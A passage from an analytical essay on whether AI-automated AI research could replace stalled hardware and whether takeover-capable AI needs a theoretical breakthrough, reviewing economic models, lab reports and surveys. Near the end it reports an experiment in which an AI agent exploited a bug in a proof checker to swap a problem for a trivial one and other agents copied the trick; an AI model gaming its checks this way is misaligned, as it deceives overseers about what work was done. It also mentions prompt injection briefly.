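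As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning and 8-fold from data. The split is guesswork, but it implies that software alone made training about 100 times cheaper in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than most published estimates but faster than the price-performance of AI chips has improved.

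### What would stop, and what could continue

Much of the past progress at the frontier came from increases in computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to training compute. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, while the compute of the top model grew about 5,000-fold. The 5,000-fold figure relies on an unofficial estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and may well be too high, but leaving out such estimates did not change the main result. Software mattered much more for less advanced models. The compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold.

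They excluded reasoning models, however, whose progress has since depended least on larger training runs. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 0.56 higher on the *Rosetta Stone* scale, about as much as leading models usually gain in a year. It was trained partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems.

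Reinforcement learning may depend on scale, since training has nothing to reward if a model never solves a problem. Small models also seem to stop improving sooner. Forethought considers this dependence likely but finds no conclusive evidence. If computing power stalled, though, developers would still have their existing large models, which succeed often enough to learn from many kinds of problem. Developers might run short of good problems and reliable ways to check answers before they ran short of compute.

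Longer reasoning can also improve results without a larger training run. Ho estimates that the early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved. But each answer takes more inference compute, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips could give longer reasoning to only some users or tasks. More efficient inference would gradually ease that limit.

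A stall would also make new methods harder to find. A scale-dependent improvement can look useless in a small test, and large tests compete for chips with everything else. On the other hand, few researchers have yet had the chance to experiment at the scale of today's largest runs. They might go on finding methods suited to that scale for years after it stopped growing. (Whether AI could do that research itself is a separate question.)

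Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large ones within a few years. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averaged four estimates, giving half the weight to *The Price of Progress*, and got about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how much each rate would increase effective compute over five years if physical compute stayed fixed.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
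|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, leaving out scale-dependent changes | 1.09-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | about 10-fold |
| Tadepalli, average of four estimates | 2.5-fold | about 100-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, leading models | 6-fold | about 7,800-fold |
| Anson Ho, best guess with post-training | 10-fold | 100,000-fold |

For comparison, training compute would increase about 3,100-fold in five years at its present growth rate. The two lowest rates leave out post-training, so algorithms would probably improve faster than those rates during a stall. The two highest rates are probably too high, because they probably include gains that developers got only by training larger models.

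Forecasts of AI progress during a stall differ just as much. The rule that Ho, Denain and colleagues use implies that software alone would raise the capability of leading models by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 when compute grows too. Progress would then continue at a little over half its present pace, and a step like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take nearly two years. But that rule does not account for scale-dependence. The rule that Whitfill and colleagues use implies that AI agents would stop improving if compute stopped growing, but it is based on years in which compute grew steadily, and evidence from those years can't establish what would happen in a stall. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat and more investment in algorithms to partly offset the slowdown.

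The success of GPT-5 makes it hard to believe that AI progress would stop completely if compute stalled, but the experiments on scale make it unlikely that better software alone could sustain the full pace. A complete stall is also an extreme case, because better chips would keep adding some compute even if spending levelled off.

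## Could AI that does AI research make up for missing hardware?

AI that does AI research could make up for missing hardware only if better software adds research capacity faster than new ideas get harder to find, and if the extra AI researchers can make progress without many more chips for experiments. Published estimates disagree on whether each condition holds. Some laboratories report that AI already speeds up their work, but they have been adding chips at the same time, so their experience is weak evidence about what would happen if hardware progress stalled.

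A fairly modest speedup in software progress could make up for the missing hardware. Training compute grows about fivefold a year. If software improves 2.5-fold a year, as in Tadepalli's average, effective compute grows 12.5-fold. To keep up that pace with no new hardware, software would have to progress about 2.8 times as fast as it does now. If software already improves sixfold a year, 1.9 times its current rate would be enough. A software intelligence explosion would go much further, because AI would improve AI software, the better software would do better research, and progress would keep accelerating while hardware stayed fixed.

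### The feedback loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the loop with a model that economists use for innovation in general. (Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.) Let $A$ be the level of software and $L$ the amount of research labour. Software then grows at the rate

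$$g = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra labour helps. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, each doubling of $A$ halves the growth that the same researchers can achieve.

When software and the workforce both grow steadily, the ratio $r=\lambda/\beta$ is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the workforce.

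If AI takes over all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. $L$ then rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, if $r$ is above 1. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

If $\beta$ = 1, the first doubling takes a year and $r$ = 1.5, each later doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and software improves a thousandfold in 3.3 years. If $r$ = 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and the same improvement takes 30 years. If $r$ = 1, it takes ten years. The model can't hold forever when $r$ = 1.5, because it implies infinitely many doublings within about three and a half years. Chan and colleagues accept that $r$ must eventually fall below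 1 as software approaches physical limits.

Even if $r$ is low, there could be a burst of progress when AI first takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models, and that OpenAI stops serving customers. Greenblatt, who expects the first such AIs to need a lot of compute, arrived at about 20,000. But if $\lambda$ is 0.5, even a hundredfold increase in labour would raise the pace tenfold at first, provided that nothing else held research back.

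### Is r above 1?

Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which found central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The estimate for language models was the highest, at 1.89, with a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two areas, including computer vision, extend well below 1. Tadepalli also lists an earlier study of computer chess, which estimated $r$ at 0.83.

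Averaging the three areas gives $\lambda$ = 1.40 and $\beta$ = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take five weeks.

This timetable depends on inputs that favor fast progress. The 4.5 months come from the *Rosetta Stone* study's sixfold yearly improvement, which is one of the higher estimates. At 2.5-fold a year, the same calculation gives nearly three years. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, while $\lambda$ is at most 1 in most versions of the model. With $\lambda$ set to 1 and the same $r$, the 17 months become about 23.

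A more serious problem is that the data come from years when developers were rapidly adding compute. The analysis attributes all the measured software progress to researchers, but some of it came from scale-dependent improvements, which helped only because training runs kept growing. If larger runs accounted for just under half of the measured doublings, $r$ for language models would drop to 1. Gundlach and colleagues attributed considerably more than half of the progress up to 2023 to scale-dependent improvements. Chan and colleagues agree that this biases $r$ upward, and that $r$ would be lower if compute stopped growing.

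Other errors may bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out post-training and better tools for AI agents. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though one brilliant researcher may find what many mediocre ones would miss. The analysis also measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each area, which could bias the result in either direction.

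### Why researchers need chips

An AI system that does research has to test its ideas, and tests use compute. If chips are scarce, a million such systems may spend most of their time waiting for results.

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, a company minimising its costs will use about $\sigma$ percent more compute per worker. At $\sigma$ = 0, it needs the two in fixed proportions, just as each taxi needs a driver. When $\sigma$ is above 1, it can replace either one with the other without limit.

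Suppose compute $K$ and labour $L$ have equal weight and both start at 1. The total research input $Q$ is then

$$Q=\left(\tfrac12K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent on $L$ is negative, so the labour term shrinks toward zero as labour grows. If compute stays at 1, research input can never exceed

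$$Q_{\max}=2^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

This ceiling is 2 if $\sigma$ = 0.5 and 16 if $\sigma$ = 0.8.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Research input if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.8 | If σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2-fold | 8.3-fold | 32-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2-fold | 14-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Unlimited | 2-fold | 16-fold | no limit |

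If the pace of progress is proportional to research input, software has to progress between 1.9 and 2.8 times as fast to replace the missing hardware. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, unlimited AI labour might be barely enough to achieve this at first, or might fall short. With $\sigma$ at 0.8, ten times the labour would be roughly enough. In both cases, the ceiling on research input becomes a problem later, because input stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find.

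Epoch AI made this argument using a figure from American manufacturing, where one study estimated the elasticity between labour and capital, $\sigma$, at 0.7. With that value, the ceiling would be about fivefold, but nobody had measured $\sigma$ for AI research.

### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure $\sigma$ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, $\sigma$ should be high.

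By that test it is 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute. If ideas don't get harder too quickly, an explosion is then possible.

But a company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments, since a method that works in a small model can fail in a big one. Whitfill and Wu reran the analysis, replacing compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. Because training runs grew so fast, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies kept shifting their spending toward compute. This analysis gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion could then happen only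 if ideas got easier to find as software improved. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

The data can't show which of the two is right. They consist of 27 observations, one for each company and year. The headcounts mix researchers with other staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest input is research compute. A press report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

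### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson had already answered the manufacturing version of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas AI might multiply research labour by many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

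A factory with twice the staff and the same machines gains little in a year or two, but over decades it can also find ways of working that suit its new mix of inputs. Long-run estimates of $\sigma$ are closer to 1. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Another reply is that the scarce input to research is experiments, and more efficient software lets researchers run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that better software reduces the compute needed for those experiments and for the frontier model equally, so the ratio between the two stays the same. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.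 This is good evidence against the sceptic if the measured progress came from research. To the extent that it came from training larger and larger models with old ideas, it could have continued even if research had been slowing down.

Davidson also finds the ceilings implausibly low. A ceiling of ten would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers, working on today's chips, could not speed up progress more than tenfold. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, rewrite every program for speed and look for routes that need little compute. Only one such route would have to work. The argument rests mostly on intuition and on conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

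Davidson guesses that $\sigma$ lies between about 0.83 and 1. Within that range, the bottleneck hardly matters until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. That growth would fit about four and a half years of combined hardware and software progress, at the present rate, into one year. Making up for the missing hardware would take less growth, so it should be more likely.

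### More researchers or better ones

Tadepalli objects to the standard model's use of a single number to describe software, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides progress into capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and efficiency (how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute).

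An explosion needs AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it. Each kind of progress has its own version of $r$, and the lower of the two determines whether an explosion happens.

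Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, based largely on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it doesn't address the main objection to an explosion, which is that too little compute would prevent it.

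Time may also be a bottleneck. A large training run can take three months or more, and the improved model can't help with research until training finishes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic. Its reproduction number measures how strongly a small gain in research ability feeds into further gains, relative to how fast progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, gains grow from one generation of models to the next. But a small gain can multiply only by about that number in each cycle, however much research a laboratory does. If the number is 1.5 and each cycle takes three months, the gain grows at most about fivefold in a year. Laboratories could shorten the cycle by improving a finished model through post-training, though nobody knows how much that would help.

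In Burtsev's model, more money or chips can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may look like ordinary progress at first. A single steep rise in benchmark scores therefore isn't enough to tell whether progress has become self-amplifying.

### What the laboratories report

The companies' own figures show that AI does much of their research work. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This second measure is an index that weights tasks by the time people spend on them, and it relies partly on ratings by Anthropic's model, Claude.

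The amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of progress. METR (2026) points out that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, or produce a lot of low-value code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's November report on how often its agents succeed. In October, agents completed without help 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep three months of access to the best agents. Taken literally, this means that agents make each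 remaining person about 1.7 times as productive.

The agents' abilities are also very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they nonetheless fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference. OpenAI's researchers still complain about the agents' judgement. They credit people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but say Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* treats this weakness as an unresolved bottleneck, but allows that self-improvement may not require such research.

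METR found in November that scores on clearly defined tasks at Anthropic were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true, since AI could contribute a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed.

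Even METR's 1.9 doesn't show that AI could replace missing hardware, because Anthropic was adding hardware throughout. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), has the same problem. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than ever, but the company's compute had also grown significantly. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such counts, and thinks compute may become a more important limit as others disappear. An episode in August suggests that chips were already scarce. New security rules cut the computing power that OpenAI's researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently already had other uses for it.

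The laboratories' critics and defenders disagree about much the same quantity as the economists do. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain in researchers' productivity about ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a roughly 40-fold speedup in researchers' work, and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. In the formula for research input, with equal weights, doubling $Q$ takes about 40 times the labour if $\sigma$ is just above 0.5, and a little under five times if $\sigma$ is 0.8. The comparison is rough, because working faster is not the same as having more workers, but it shows that two informed guesses about $\sigma$ are still far apart.

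### Measurements that would settle the question

The most direct test would be for a laboratory to give comparable teams the same chips for experiments but different amounts of AI labour, then compare how much each team improves training efficiency. If a team with ten times the labour made only slightly more progress, compute would be the bottleneck. The laboratory would also have to check the winning methods in a large model, since small experiments can mislead. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether better AI researchers were keeping up with harder problems, that is, whether $r$ is above 1.

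Without such experiments, the most useful number is the rate at which leading models become more efficient at a fixed set of tasks. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth. To estimate $r$ and $\sigma$, outsiders would also need to know how companies divide their research budgets among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures, because existing rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or don't specify what to measure.

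## Is a theoretical breakthrough still needed?

The evidence doesn't show that takeover-capable AI needs a theoretical breakthrough, though it may well need ideas that nobody has had yet. Developers keep adding new methods to language models, and this has reduced some weaknesses that critics thought were fundamental. Step 3's claim that the theory is not in sight matters only if this gradual progress stalls.

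### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. They presented it as a better way to translate text and did not start from a theory of intelligence. The transformer lets a model compare every word in a passage directly with every other word, instead of reading them in order, which suits chips that do many calculations at once.

Developers later applied reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and feedback, to the reasoning that language models write out. Language models and reinforcement learning both existed already, but how well they worked together was new.

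A new learning principle would be a more fundamental change. Today's neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes small adjustments to their parameters to reduce error. Human-level AI might need a different procedure, such as the one Byrnes believes the human cortex uses. No developer is known to have such a procedure, and nobody knows how long it would take to find one.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study written mostly at Google DeepMind, separates "evolutions" of the current paradigm from "paradigm shifts". Evolutions are changes that many researchers are already working on with leading models. Paradigm shifts are more dramatic, such as a completely new architecture or way of optimising a network. By this standard, reasoning training was an evolution and the transformer was arguably a paradigm shift, but both came out of ordinary research.

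The sceptics' argument looks stronger than it is because the word "breakthrough" is ambiguous. If it covers advances like the transformer, AI may well need another, but ordinary research can supply it. If it means only a new learning principle, the wait could be very long, but sceptics would still have to show that AI needs one.

### What researchers expect

Sceptics can point to a survey in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, about two thirds worked mainly in academia, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose their topics, and only about 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, so the AGI figure may come from far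 fewer than 475 people.

The question was also narrow. Someone could have called scaling up the approaches of 2025 "very unlikely" to succeed and still expected developers to reach AGI within five years by extending those approaches.

Later surveys used different questions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and skilled forecasters, whose median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such forecasts can be graded. The survey counted AI as AGI only if it outperformed top-tenth experts on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with an investor's annual report that predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it.

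In November 2026, a 12-member panel convened by Stanford University concluded that scaling was running short of good data and that leading models cost too much to train. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report* that the panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms and from smaller models that reason for longer. The panel is sceptical about scaling, but it isn't forecasting that progress must wait for new theory.

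*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) divides the dispute into two questions, whether scaling will keep bringing gains and whether those gains lead to general intelligence at all. The answer to the second depends on particular abilities that critics say are missing.

### Learning continually from experience

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't get better with experience the way a person does over years in a job. Developers can't simply keep training it on each new task, because a network that learns new material tends to lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

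The AAAI report lists continual learning among the fundamental shortcomings of current designs, according to The Decoder. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also considers it a critical gap, but he told Axios in 2026 that scaling up existing techniques might close it, or that it might take one or two new breakthroughs.

The critics are right that the models in use lack continual learning. In 2022 the writer Gwern Branwen predicted, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that continual learning would simply emerge once developers trained large models on a constant stream of new data. In a 2025 note, Branwen maintained that research strongly supported this prediction but conceded that nobody was using continual learning in practice.

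Developers rely on substitutes instead. Agents write notes and look them up later, and developers train the next model on useful work that the last one produced. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, which made people far more capable through books and tools while their genes hardly changed. The comparison has limits, because notes hold facts better than skills, just as it is hard to learn to swim from a book, and anything learned through training has to wait for the next model, which may be months away.

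### Learning from few examples

Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million words, less than a hundred-thousandth as many. The comparison isn't exact, because people also learn through their senses and start with an evolved brain.

A trained model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions. *Position* (2026), which favours systems of cooperating agents over ever-larger models, quotes DeepMind researchers who claimed in 2022 that scaling would produce an agent that could learn further tasks "with little extra data". But models still fail on tasks that differ from their training data, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that researchers disagree about whether more scaling would fix this.

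Where a good simulator exists, developers can make up for slow learning by using more compute for practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. Slow learning would be most limiting in situations such as a diplomatic crisis or a new disease, which offer few examples and have no realistic simulator.

### Reliability over long tasks

Small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins everything, it completes $n$ steps with probability

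$$P=p^n$$

An AI agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent per step raises that to 90 percent. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore look like a sudden new ability. These figures assume that any mistake ruins the task, so an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better.

The AAAI researchers said in 2025 that AI systems struggled with long-term planning. According to Claw Times, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the best agents still scored about half as well as PhD specialists on complex, multistep work. Genewein and colleagues add that models still have trouble making sound decisions in interactive environments.

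In software, however, agents can now sustain work on very long projects. In 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner supervised Claude in translating the roughly 500,000 lines of the Bun project from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Software made this easier because compilers and automated tests expose many mistakes immediately. In a contract negotiation, an agent may not learn of its mistake until the other side has ended the talks.

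### A usable model of the physical world

Yann LeCun has long argued that AI needs a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. Fortune (2025) quotes LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that developers will not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up" large language models. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) also cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as a critic of generative AI on world models.

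AAAI's chapter on robots and other embodied AI raises the concern that a system that only reads text or watches video can learn which things tend to go together, but cannot test what its own actions cause. Genewein and colleagues mention a related problem with learning from records of other people's decisions. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug after seeing a scan, and the record contains the prescription but not the scan. A model that imitates the record may prescribe the drug by guesswork, then treat its own prescription as a sign that the patient has the disease it treats.

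This is a flaw in learning by imitation, but training by trial and feedback reduces it, because the model then learns from the results of its own actions. The AAAI chapter itself sees no intrinsic obstacle to human-level embodied agents, and does not consider a body strictly necessary for learning about causes. Genewein and colleagues count world models as an active area of research within the current paradigm.

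### The scaling hypothesis and its record

According to the scaling hypothesis, networks gain new abilities as developers give them more parameters, data and compute, without anyone having to invent a method for each ability. Branwen suggests that some abilities, such as reasoning, appear late because they only occasionally change the best prediction of the next word. Knowing facts improves predictions far more often, so a model learns facts first and starts to benefit from reasoning only after it has made the easier gains.

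Branwen's 2022 forecasts have a mixed record. Branwen predicted better generated video, voices and music, and suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement. Branwen also expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use powerful models, and later called this the most important mistake. A prediction that the largest image models would stop being fooled by deliberately misleading pictures remained unproven in 2025, partly because researchers had turned to smaller models.

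Branwen also expected at least one shift that nobody would predict, like the sudden rise in 2020 of diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise. So although Branwen strongly advocated scaling, he did not expect it to work without new ideas.

*Position* quotes a stronger claim by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote the *Noema* article with Richards that puts present harms ahead of superintelligence. So a person can give priority to present harms without believing that AI lacks some essential theory.

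### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest recent evidence that present methods can achieve a great deal comes from mathematics. Fortune (2026) dates AI's rapid advance in the subject to mid-2025, when AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős.

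In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. It proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Quanta Magazine, smoothness matters because mathematicians have sometimes used irregular forces to make fluids behave abnormally, but the prize problem asks about smooth ones.

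People contributed too. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI has denied all such allegations.

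On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a known estimate. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that Alpöge published a four-page note and code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, but no paper.

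Volunteers checked the proof within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs verified the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge guided the search for the proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

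These proofs are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't sustain long chains of exact reasoning. They are also relevant to the AAAI survey, in which 62 percent of those who answered thought at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit rules. Lean is symbolic, but language models devised much of the proofs.

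### Problems with a checker and problems without one

A proof checker makes search much easier. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand succeeds and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

where $p$ is 0.001. With 5,000 attempts, that is over 99 percent. The checker picks out the correct attempt, and the developer can also use it to train the model. Without a checker, somebody has to choose among 5,000 plausible answers, of which about five are right.

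Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about open-ended work, which involves deciding what to attempt and judging whether the result is good. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, said the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Terence Tao expects people to keep deciding which results matter, even if AI produces proofs faster than anyone can review them.

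Before the experiments for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the co-authors were asked what would probably stop an AI agent from meeting the highest standard. Seven chose creativity and judgement, and only one chose execution. These answers are predictions from a small group of colleagues.

Automatic checkers can fail, even in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents exposed the cheating to their peers and staged a boycott. Developers who train AI on increasingly hard tasks need checks that stay reliable as the tasks get harder. Genewein and colleagues consider building such checks an unsolved problem that could slow progress.

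Dangerous abilities involve both kinds of work. A computer can quickly check whether an intruder has got into a system, just as it can check whether a program runs faster. But winning a politician's trust takes months, and a failed attempt may rule out a second.

### Extending the paradigm

Genewein and colleagues take a position between the sceptics and the believers in scaling. They agree with the sceptics that simply training larger transformers to predict text will not lead to AGI or artificial superintelligence (ASI). They define AGI as roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and would count a system as ASI only if it outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

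Developers no longer rely on text prediction alone. They add reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, document retrieval, and software that lets models use tools. The later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as the first stage, or more. Genewein and colleagues list several stubborn weaknesses, including invented facts, instructions hidden in documents that hijack a model, and poor judgement under uncertainty. These extensions have reduced all of these weaknesses to some degree. The paradigm might therefore develop fairly smoothly into AGI and beyond, though Genewein and colleagues don't rule out that some weakness will turn out to be fundamental.

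One obstacle that might require a breakthrough is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already put into words, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, could work its way to general relativity. They add that even if they are right, many AIs that each stayed near human level might still achieve far more together than any person could.

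This is the most convincing position on scaling because it fits both the AAAI survey and what has happened since. But it is hard to test. "Improved to some degree" could describe a weakness that is about to disappear or one that will last for decades, and once a new method works, it is easy to call it just an extension of the old ones.

### How long could a missing breakthrough take?

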